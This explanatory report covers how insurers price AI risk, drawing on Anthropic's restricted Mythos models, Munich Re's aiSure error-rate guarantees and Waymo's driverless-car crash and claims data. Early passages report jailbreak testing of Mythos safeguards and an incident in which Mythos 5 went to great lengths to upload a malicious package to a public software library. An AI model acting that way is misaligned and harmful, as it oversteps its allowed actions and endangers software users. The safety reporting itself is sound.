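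In one hacking test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of using the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. But the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

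As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not rely on the formal threshold alone. A separate Anthropic framework has two levels of hacking risk, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one. It still added the blocking safeguards because it was worried about the test results.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models to comply with a US export control directive. With the government's approval, it later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. A company that had built its product on Fable 5 could have lost income during the suspension even if the model had made no mistakes. An insurer covering many such companies against interruption would have received all their claims at once.

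Anthropic has kept the two-track arrangement. According to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos model is available only to vetted security and life-science organizations, while the public gets Fable 5.2. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and said it had no plans to release a stronger internal model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic has separately described an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library.

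The same August report disclosed that the biological-weapon classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as more serious than the new rating. The gap shows that an estimate of residual risk can be wrong because a safeguard was not running, which no test of the model would reveal. It doesn't show that anyone misused the model.

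### What other developers and the law require

OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Anthropic's 24-hour check served a similar purpose to the first review, since a model can do damage before customers have access to it. A safety case makes the reasoning easier to challenge, but it doesn't have to include a probability.

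The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. For each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. As with Article 9, the developer sets the criteria itself. The developer also estimates probability and severity, but may give these estimates in words.

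Three American states regulate frontier developers directly. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require frameworks and 72-hour incident reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state required when Illinois passed the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could help an insurer check whether a developer follows its own framework, but not estimate how much harm to expect if it does.

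### Why a release decision does not give an insurer a price

A threshold sorts models into those that need more protection and those that don't. A model just above the threshold may get the same treatment as one far above it, although the second is much more dangerous. Thresholds are usually based on what a model can do, whereas losses depend on how many people try to misuse it and how well their victims defend themselves.

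Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in June 2026 that restricted access makes pricing even harder. Pocock, who wrote the firm's summary, describes restricted models as a fourth category alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," he told Insurance Business (*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Insurers would add a margin for uncertainty, which would raise costs for everyone. They might also have to use proxies instead of testing models directly, according to (Re)in Asia's *Gallagher Re warns restricted AI models could force insurers to price "uncertainty"* (2026).

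The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published results, so restricted access does not rule out independent testing. Gallagher Re's other complaint, according to Global Reinsurance, is that standard tests measure how well a model performs and not how it fails, but this applies equally to models anyone can buy.

How much an insurer would gain from testing Mythos Preview depends on what it covers. If its customer uses the model to write software, the customer's losses will depend on the model's mistakes, and testing is as useful as it was for the retailer's refund assistant. If its customers are potential victims of hackers, their losses come to roughly this:

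*expected annual loss = attacks per year × chance that each succeeds × cost of each success*

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small companies with weak security, and criminals use a model like Mythos Preview to attack 100 of them a year. If 60% of the attacks succeed, as in The Last Ones, and each success costs $250,000, the expected loss is $15 million. The 60% comes from only 10 attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, which puts the expected loss between $6.5 million and $22 million. The number of attacks is a guess. With 10 a year the expected loss is $1.5 million, and with 1,000 it is $150 million. Unlimited access to the model would help the insurer estimate the success rate but would barely help it estimate the number of attacks.

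Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate all these quantities in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They built nine models of cyberattacks and had human experts, and AI systems playing experts, translate test scores into the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the harm. Simulations then combined the estimates. One of their tests was Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 of the puzzles 10 times each, and the model solved them every time. A more capable model would get the same score, and so the same estimated risk, even if it were much more dangerous.

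Cost may be a better starting point. An article on Project Glasswing from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, reworks the AI Security Institute's data on how far a model gets through The Last Ones for a given amount of computation. An analyst could use this to estimate the price of an attack. Criminals probably attack more often when attacks are cheap, but the analyst would still have to guess how much more often.

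*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using test scores as "quasi-actuarial" data when pricing insurance for AI agents. It argues that claims records will always lag behind what agents can do, because the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles about every four months. Although its lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, the paper does not extend this method to the most extreme risks, for which it recommends special institutions and government support.

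Insurers responded to Mythos Preview without waiting for better estimates. They first reconsidered policy wordings and exclusions rather than prices, according to Garlick (2026) in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*.

### Reducing a risk that nobody can price

A restriction can be worthwhile even if nobody knows the size of the risk. Suppose keeping Mythos Preview off the market prevents nine in ten of the attacks in the example. The expected loss falls from $150 million to $15 million if there would have been 1,000 attacks, or from $1.5 million to $150,000 if there would have been 10. Most of the benefit goes to companies that have no contract with Anthropic, and to their insurers. Gallagher Re's argument concerns the margin that insurers add for uncertainty, but if the restriction prevents enough attacks, cover could cost less even with a larger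 margin.

The size of the benefit is debatable. Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026) reports that Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, thinks the media exaggerated the danger and that companies are in the same arms race with hackers as before AI. If Williamson is right, the restriction prevented few attacks. Anthropic predicted in April that similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to less careful developers, so much of the benefit depended on how many flaws its partners could fix before then.

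Restricting customer access also does little to reduce the risk from a misaligned model inside Anthropic. Staff had been using Mythos Preview since February, and all six possibilities in Anthropic's risk update concern what the model might do within the company.

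## Munich Re's aiSure: insuring a measured error rate

Many AI models do one narrow job thousands of times a day, such as flagging payments with stolen credit cards, and their users later learn which answers were wrong. An insurer can count these errors, which makes them much easier to price than future attacks by hackers. Munich Re has insured such models since 2018 under the name aiSure. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that few customers bought the policy at first, but demand grew and the company formed a dedicated team in 2021.

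Most of the public evidence about aiSure comes from Munich Re and its customers, whose case studies are marketing and rarely give a price or a coverage limit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions using mostly public material of this kind. It warns that this material shows what insurers claim to cover, which may differ from what a policy would pay.

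### How a performance guarantee works

Munich Re gets more of its AI business from developers than from companies that use AI. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a developer that promises its customers that its software will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the software catches fewer, the developer compensates the customers and Munich Re reimburses the developer. Munich Re also insures companies against failures of models they use themselves, and against lawsuits alleging that an AI system discriminated.

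A small developer has good reason to insure such a promise. Suppose it has sold the same model to 100 customers and would owe each $100,000 if the model became less accurate. That could happen for all 100 at once, and the developer would then owe $10 million. If it can't pay that, its guarantee is worth little unless an insurer backs it.

The insurance also helps the developer sell its model. Customers can't easily tell a good model from a bad one, but a developer with a bad model should find cover expensive or impossible to get. In the podcast episode *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter at Munich Re, compares the policy to a stamp of approval from TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, except that Munich Re also puts its own money at risk.

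### Contracts with public terms

The table gives the terms of four contracts. The first comes from Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021) on Fraugster, a fraud-prevention company in Berlin. Bärnreuther described the next two, and the last is Munich Re's example of cover for a company's own model.

| What the model does | What triggers a payment | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Detects credit card fraud for online shops | More chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) than expected | A deductible, exclusions and a limit, with no figures |
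| Finds faults in solar panels | A missed fault or a false alarm | The developer pays its customer, then claims from Munich Re |
| Estimates the health of electric car batteries | An estimate that is wrong by more than 2% | The customer gets eight times the fee it paid the developer for assessing that battery |
| Values property for a bank's mortgages | A mistake that a human valuer would not have made | Munich Re reviews the model first |

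The solar guarantee allows no errors, so Munich Re pays for occasional mistakes even when the model's performance hasn't declined. Bärnreuther says a 99% guarantee would have a different price. The bank's contract seems harder to apply, because human valuers also make mistakes and often disagree.

Other insurers now sell this cover. Mosaic Insurance offers up to €15 million with Munich Re's backing, according to The Royal Gazette. Each contract has its own threshold for the AI's performance, such as finding 95% of defects or valuing a property within 10% of its sale price.

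The most complicated public example is a loan-screening tool from MKIII, an American startup with 11 employees. The tool uses more than 4,000 variables to predict whether a borrower will default, and MKIII trained it on over 5 million loan records, according to Munich Re's *Case Study* on the company. Munich Re covers MKIII's losses from inaccurate predictions. Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?* summarizes a Financial Times report that mortgage lenders together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions in cover. MKIII said this would let them make hundreds of millions of dollars in home loans. Its co-founder Bryan Adler said the main benefit was that lenders could hold less capital against the loans.

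The insurance pays if borrowers default more often than predicted because of "excess errors" by the model, according to the chief executive of Armilla, an AI insurance startup that tested the model. Lucas says the insurance excludes defaults due to interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation. But Munich Re's product page, *aiSure*, lists "shifts in borrower behavior" among the things it covers, and borrowers behave differently in a recession. Suppose the model predicts 20 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, unemployment rises, and 50 default. The insurer and MKIII then have to agree on how many of the 30 extra defaults resulted from the model's errors.

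Armilla AI (2025) describes its own warranty on the same model more simply, as paying for verified losses if accuracy falls below a tested threshold. In February 2026, MKIII began offering its product together with fraud insurance from Instnt. *Munich Re and Swiss Re back Instnt and MKIII’s new fully-indemnified lending* (Mixides, 2026) quotes Adler calling fraud "the only gap in our coverage". If Lucas is right about economic shocks, Adler's claim overstates the coverage, and a lender that held less capital because of the insurance could have too little in a recession.

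### What Munich Re examines

Suppose a factory buys a model that inspects photographs of machine parts for defects. The developer wants to guarantee its error rate.

Munich Re and the developer first agree on the conditions under which the guarantee applies. Munich Re's Michael Berger said in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications* that the company can't guarantee a model used outside the agreed specifications. For the factory, these might cover the types of part, the camera and the lighting.

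Munich Re then studies how the developer built the model and will maintain it, including where the training data came from and who labeled it. The labels matter because an error is a mismatch between the model's output and the label. If the factory's inspectors become stricter about scratches, the measured error rate will change even if the model and the parts do not.

The two sides then need a metric for the model's performance, which here is the share of parts it misjudges. In a test on 10,000 parts it has not seen before, the model makes 200 errors, or 2%. Munich Re also looks at results from stress tests, at different times and for different subsets of the data, according to *Insuring AI*, a presentation by one of its underwriters (Prosiegel, 2023).

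Breaking the results into subsets can expose a risk that the average hides. Suppose 9,000 of the test parts were steel and 1,000 were aluminum. The model misjudged 90 steel parts (1%) and 110 aluminum ones (11%). If the factory starts making 40% of its parts from aluminum, the overall error rate will rise to 5%, even though the model's error rate for each metal stays the same.

Statisticians call this covariate shift. If X is the photograph and Y is the correct verdict, the data follow a joint distribution:

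*P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)*

In covariate shift, P(X) changes, so the model receives a different mix of photographs. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same photograph has a different correct verdict, for example because the inspectors have become stricter. People often call both "model drift", although the world may have changed while the model stayed the same.

### Pricing a 3% guarantee

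The factory inspects 50,000 parts a year, and the developer guarantees that the model will misjudge no more than 3% of them. The factory receives $100 for each error above that limit.

The true error rate might be higher than the measured 2% because the test included only 10,000 parts. The standard error of the test is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. The error rate among the year's 50,000 parts also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. The two are independent, so they combine to √(0.14² + 0.06²), or about 0.15 points. The guaranteed rate is one point above the measured rate, more than six times this combined error, so the chance of a breach by bad luck alone is far below one in a million.

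The insurer is therefore really covering the risk that the data will change. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the error rate rises to 5% for the whole year. The model would make 2,500 errors, 1,000 more than the guarantee allows, and the insurer would pay $100,000. The expected payout is:

*0.05 × (0.05 − 0.03) × 50,000 × $100 = $5,000*

The choice of guarantee changes both the price and what the insurance covers.

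| Guaranteed maximum error rate | Expected payout from chance | Expected payout from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,900 | $7,500 | $10,400 |
| 2.2% | $300 | $7,000 | $7,300 |
| 3% | Almost $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 4% | Almost $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

If the threshold were 2%, the insurer would pay something in about half of all years even without drift. At 3%, the factory bears the cost of ordinary errors itself. If each error costs $100, the factory loses about $100,000 in a normal year and gets nothing from the insurer. In the bad year it loses $250,000 and gets $100,000 back.

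If insurers pay out 60% of premiums, as in the retailer's example, the premium for the 3% guarantee would be about $8,300. That might not cover the examination. Bärnreuther says Munich Re's data scientists still look at each case individually, and a week of their time could easily cost more than the expected payout. The cover makes more sense for a developer with 100 such customers, since one examination would serve them all. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions methods for pricing a model's performance automatically. It cites *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023), which deals with models that predict a number, such as a house price, from data whose distribution is unknown.

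The 5% chance of drift is the least well-supported number in the calculation. The 10,000 tests measure how good the model is today and provide almost no information about how it will perform on next year's parts. Past performance helps, but even if the model has run for five years without a bad one, the true chance of a bad year could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An insurer that has followed 100 similar models for five years each can estimate this chance much better, and after eight years in the business Munich Re may have more such data than anyone else.

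Bärnreuther described one case in which drift did cause a loss. A fraud-detection model that Munich Re insured had learned that hotel bookings made at short notice were a good sign of fraud. During COVID, ordinary customers began booking at short notice too. The model flagged more honest customers and missed more fraud, and the developer couldn't retrain it quickly enough. Munich Re paid several small losses. Testing the model more thoroughly in 2019 would probably not have revealed the problem unless the testers had simulated a sudden change in travel habits.

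### Monitoring and retraining

Catching drift quickly can save the insurer a lot of money. Suppose the factory's error rate jumps to 5% on January 1. The payout depends on when the developer notices and restores the rate to 2%:

| Model restored after | Average error rate for the year | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.75% | $0 |
| 6 months | 3.5% | $25,000 |
| Never | 5% | $100,000 |

The first row depends on measuring the error rate over a whole year. If the contract measured it every quarter, the same three months of drift would cost the insurer $25,000.

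Once the error rate passes 3%, the developer has less reason to fix the model quickly, because the insurer pays for each additional error. A deductible leaves the developer with part of that cost, and the insurer can also make monitoring and retraining conditions of the cover. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), a mathematical study of such contracts, supports requiring retraining. It finds that when a model drifts, only retraining brings the risk of very large losses back to its original level; adjusting the score at which the model rejects a part isn't enough. But the retrained model is in effect a new one, so the insurer needs new test results before it can rely on the old price.

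The insurer also has to trust the reported error rate. Berger explained that developers lock in a model's predictions before comparing them with the correct answers, so no one can change a prediction afterward. The payout also grows with the size of the shortfall, so exaggerating a small failure earns only a little extra. Both methods require someone to find out the correct answers. A factory can have inspectors recheck a sample of parts each week, while a mortgage lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default.

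### Where the method works

A guarantee like the factory's meets most of Berliner's criteria for an insurable risk. Errors are frequent enough to measure, each costs little, and the insurer tests the model instead of relying on the customer's description of it. Even if the model misjudged every part, the payout would be $4.85 million, and a policy limit would reduce that.

It may fail the criterion of independence. If 100 factories have the same cover, the insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year in total. If their models drift independently, it will pay more than $1 million in only about 1% of years. If all the factories use the same model and it drifts, the insurer will pay nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $10 million in the other. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), by researchers at Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, simulates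 three ways in which different models come to make errors at the same time. It finds substantial combined risks when models have similar algorithms, training data or foundation models. Bärnreuther says Munich Re works through such scenarios and limits how much it could lose in them.

The calculation also assumes that every error costs about $100. That is reasonable if the parts are door handles and the contract fixes the payment. If they are brake parts, almost all errors will still be cheap, but one missed crack could kill several people, and a test that counts errors would count it the same as a missed scratch. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) mentions an industrial robot in South Korea that crushed a man after mistaking him for a box. It also reviews 137 AI lawsuits, mostly American, over harms including injury, discrimination and invasion of privacy. Most were still unresolved, so it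 could not estimate how much such cases cost.

A performance guarantee also covers only what the two sides agreed to measure. If the factory's model leaks serial numbers from the photographs to a competitor, its error rate will not change, so the guarantee will not pay out.

### Generative AI

Munich Re insured its first large language model in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and now offers cover for hallucinations (false statements by a model) and copyright infringement. Its paper *Insuring Generative AI* (February 2024) acknowledges that generative models are harder to measure. A request for a product description, for example, has many acceptable answers, and people will disagree about which are good. A model can also be excellent at one task and poor at another.

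Munich Re's solution is to turn the work back into a task with right and wrong answers. It limits the evaluation to a single task and asks the developer to restrict the topics and format of requests. Munich Re and the developer define exactly what counts as a hallucination and test a representative sample of the permitted requests. The retailer's assistant could qualify if it answered only questions about the refund policy, but a general chatbot could not.

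Under the terms in the 2024 paper, the insurance pays only if the model falls short of the agreed threshold and damage also occurs. Suppose the retailer's assistant has a guaranteed error rate of 1% and an actual rate of 0.8%, and one of its wrong answers leads a customer to injure himself. The retailer receives no payment because the assistant's error rate is below the guaranteed rate.

The developer of such an assistant usually builds it on another company's foundation model, which can change without warning. Munich Re therefore requires closer monitoring and suggests pausing the cover, changing the guaranteed threshold or charging more if the foundation model gets worse. Each response protects the insurer by returning some of the risk to the customer. Pausing is the most drastic, because the factory's guarantee mainly insured against deterioration. If the insurer can pause cover as soon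 as it expects a decline, the customer is protected mainly against sudden declines that the insurer didn't foresee.

For discrimination, the insurer and the customer have to choose a measure of fairness, but a court may still find a model discriminatory even if it passes the chosen test. Copyright has the same problem. Munich Re can generate a large sample of images and count how many closely resemble protected ones, but a court may apply a different standard of resemblance.

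Suppose 3 out of 10,000 test images are too similar to protected work. A company that publishes a million images should then expect about 300 such images, though with so few in the test, the true figure could be anywhere from about 60 to 880. To estimate the expected loss, the insurer also needs to know how many artists will notice and sue, and how often they will win. If 1% of the 300 images lead to a successful claim at $30,000 each, the company will owe $90,000 plus legal costs. If 20% do, it will owe $1.8 million plus legal costs. The insurer can't find out which percentage is closer by testing the model.

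Munich Re now sells a policy that covers developers and users against such lawsuits, including their legal costs. The 2024 paper described full liability cover as a long-term aim that would follow as courts settled the law.

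## Driverless cars: safety evidence before launch and claims data after it

Munich Re's guarantees work best when individual errors cost little. A single error by a driverless car can kill someone, yet insurers have covered such cars for years. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published how it decides its software is ready and how often its cars crash after launch. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by May 2026 it had 3,791 cars in six metropolitan areas, according to The Next Web (2026). Much of the evidence comes from Waymo, but a research institute funded by insurers has done its own analysis of the crash reports.

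### What Waymo tests

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) divides the hazards into hardware faults, bad driving by the software, and failures in running the fleet, such as poor coordination with the emergency services.

Waymo uses simulation to test situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a street. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a program that puts the software through thousands of near-collisions caused by other road users. Waymo counts the collisions and serious injuries that each new version would have caused, and compares the software with a simulated human driver who is sober and watching the road. This is a stricter comparison than one with the average driver, because real drivers are sometimes drunk or distracted.

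A second program replays recordings of old journeys with the new software driving. Its main weakness is that the recordings don't show how other road users would have reacted to the new software. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, for example, Waymo has to estimate what the driver behind would have done.

Waymo uses closed tracks to check its simulator. Under hard braking, a real car should stop in the same distance as a simulated one. Waymo also tests the backup brakes and steering there, because nobody in a driverless car can take over when part of the system fails. On public roads, new software first drives with a trained operator on board. Whenever the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise, so that a crash the operator prevented still counts against the software.

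### Who approves a launch

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, lists twelve criteria for a launch. They include the predicted rate of collisions at each level of severity, how well the cars follow road rules, cybersecurity, and how often the cars get stuck or block traffic. Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the evaluation begins. The person responsible for each test method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides. In California, the state must also approve the vehicles and the area where they drive.

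The Board decides both whether and how to launch. It can release new software to a few cars first, keep them out of dense fog, or cap their mileage. Suppose Waymo is confident that a new version will cause at most two injury crashes per million miles. A cap of 500,000 miles would keep the expected number to at most one while Waymo learned more.

Like OpenAI, Waymo sets out the whole argument in a safety case. The paper describes what Waymo measures but leaves out the targets, so outsiders can't tell which results would stop a launch. Favarò and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can yet combine the different risks into one number, so the final judgment is partly qualitative. A company applying Article 9 of the EU's AI Act would have the same difficulty judging its overall residual risk.

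### Claims and crashes after launch

In December 2024, Waymo published a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin (Waymo, 2024). The study used claims as a proxy for crashes in which Waymo was at fault. It compared them with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles and adjusted to the postal codes where Waymo drives.

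Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 78, and two injury claims, where they would have had about 26. These are reductions of 88% and 92%. Waymo's cars are newer than most, so the study also compared them with recent human-driven cars that have features such as automatic braking. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the human figure is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, at 95% confidence. Both claims were still open when the study appeared, and the study compared the number of claims but not their cost.

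Waymo has since driven more than ten times as far, but the newer public evidence mostly covers crashes rather than insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research institute, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* in July 2026. The analysis counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo also regularly updates its own comparison with human drivers, using crashes that it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

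| Source | Driverless miles | What it counts | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million, to 2024 | Liability claims | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury, whoever was at fault | 82% fewer |
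| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

All of these comparisons favor Waymo, and only a very large error would reverse them, but the size of the advantage is less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different types of crashes and different periods, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the streets its cars use most. Insurers would therefore need different figures to price vehicle damage and injuries.

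The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. They also often drive empty, which lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no safer. Deaths are even harder to compare because they are rare. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of average human driving would produce only about three deaths.

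The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an American trade group, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated driving differently from human driving (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Repair costs matter because driverless cars carry expensive sensors that a minor bump can break. If a fleet had 68% fewer crashes but each cost three times as much to repair, the total repair bill would fall by only 4%.

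Actuaries deal with a short record by blending it with a longer one:

*expected claims = Z × the fleet's own rate + (1 − Z) × the human rate*

Z is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the insurer trusts the fleet's own record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this approach to fleets that move into new conditions. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo had about 0.4 claims per million miles and human drivers about 4.1. If an insurer set Z at 0.8 for cities where Waymo already drives, it would expect 1.1 claims per million miles. If it set Z at 0.2 for a city with heavy snow, it would expect 3.4 and charge about three times as much for the same car.

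### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a similar service in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, as it would after a minor collision. The woman was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet.

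Cruise already had a poor crash record. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 58.6 crashes per million miles for its driverless cars in one phase of operation and 63.9 in another, compared with 14.1 for Waymo and 15.5 for human Uber drivers in San Francisco. This record gave an insurer grounds to charge Cruise several times as much as Waymo. But the figures cover only about 44 Cruise crashes, and a crash rate does not distinguish a car that stays still after a collision from one that moves, so they could not reveal that the software might make a car drive off with a person underneath it.

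Cruise staff then showed regulators a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and a bad connection interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

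Cruise reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, a loss that insurers could handle. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the taxi service, citing the cost and growing competition. A liability policy would cover the settlement, but not the lost permits or investment.

An insurer also can't easily learn whether other operators resemble Cruise or Waymo. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but could not calculate a rate, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data. This method can show that driverless cars have a smaller share of their crashes at intersections than human drivers do, but not whether they crash more often.

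### Why cars were easier to insure than chatbots

Almost every American state and all of Europe require drivers to have liability insurance, and California requires driverless operators to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Because of these requirements, which don't exist for chatbots, careful operators can't drop out of the insurance market and leave insurers with the reckless ones, as they could in the adverse selection example.

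Courts have also spent a century deciding who pays after a car crash and how much to award for a broken leg, but they have barely begun to decide what a company owes for a chatbot's bad advice. Insurers can charge for driving by the mile, and miles vary much less in risk than chatbot conversations do. One user may ask for a recipe, and the next may ask whether to stop taking a medicine.

A car can hurt only the people near it, whereas a chatbot can give the same harmful answer to thousands of people in a day. The loss from one car crash is therefore usually within what insurers can pay, although it can still be large. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system.

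### The British rule that the insurer pays first

Ordinary car insurance depends on finding a driver at fault, and a driverless car has no driver. Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 therefore requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. A cyclist hit by such a car doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software's developer.

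The insurer can reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame. If the car's owner tampered with the software or failed to install an update that the owner should have known was critical to safety, the policy can exclude compensation for the owner. The insurer still has to pay the cyclist but can reclaim the money from the owner.

The Act moves the hardest part of the case, proving what went wrong inside the software, from an injured person to an insurer with lawyers and engineers, but it does not make that proof any easier. If insurers can't recover their payouts from developers, motorists will pay through higher premiums, and developers will have less reason to fix their software.

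A second law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, will require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers before they can be approved for launch. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the payment rule has had little testing so far.

### A policy for Uber's driverless fleets

Uber offers rides in driverless cars that other companies build and run. After a crash, the developer might blame the company that maintains the cars, which might blame the manufacturer, and each might have a different insurer. In March 2026 the broker Marsh (2026) and the insurer Apollo announced a program to replace these separate policies. According to CIR Magazine's *New insurance facility supports Uber’s AV rollout*, one master policy covers all the main participants. It includes primary cover, which pays first,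 and excess cover, which pays for losses above the primary limit.

A victim should be able to get paid without waiting for the companies to settle who was at fault, as in Britain. Uber's partners also get preferred rates, which Apollo justifies by their safety performance. Most of the industry does not publish the mileage outsiders would need to check this, though Uber has records of the trips and could share them with Apollo. Leung and colleagues count the program among the products that explicitly cover an AI risk. Marsh and Apollo have not published the program's limits, prices or exclusions.

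### One fault in every car

Unlike a human driver's bad habit, a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car in its fleet. In 2025, Austin's school district documented Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses 19 times, once while a student was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025). The cars did this because their software gave more weight to staying out of other vehicles' way than to waiting for the bus, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo's launch criteria cover both blocking traffic and obeying road rules, but its tests evidently did not reveal this conflict between them. Claims data would not have revealed it either, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone produces no claim.

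In spring 2026, Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its cars after one failed to stop fully at a flooded high-speed road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. An outside event can also make many cars fail at once if they share a weakness. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo cars stopped in traffic across San Francisco during power cuts in December 2025 and caused gridlock.

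The shared software also lets Waymo repair every car quickly. It installed the school bus fix across the fleet in 12 days. In the flooding case, it began keeping cars away from risky roads four days before the Safety Board decided on the recall, according to a report published by NHTSA. The fleet drove about half a million miles a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a fault that causes one crash per million miles would cause about six crashes during a 12-day fix.

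A fault that acts across the fleet at once, such as a corrupted update or a successful hack, would leave no time for a fix. Releasing updates to a few cars at a time guards against a corrupted update but not against a hack. At Waymo's recent crash rate, the fleet has an injury crash about once every three days. If a hacker made 1% of the cars crash on the same afternoon and each crash injured someone, the insurer would have to cover almost four months' worth of injury crashes from one day.

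## AIUC-1 and ElevenLabs: testing an AI agent as a condition of cover

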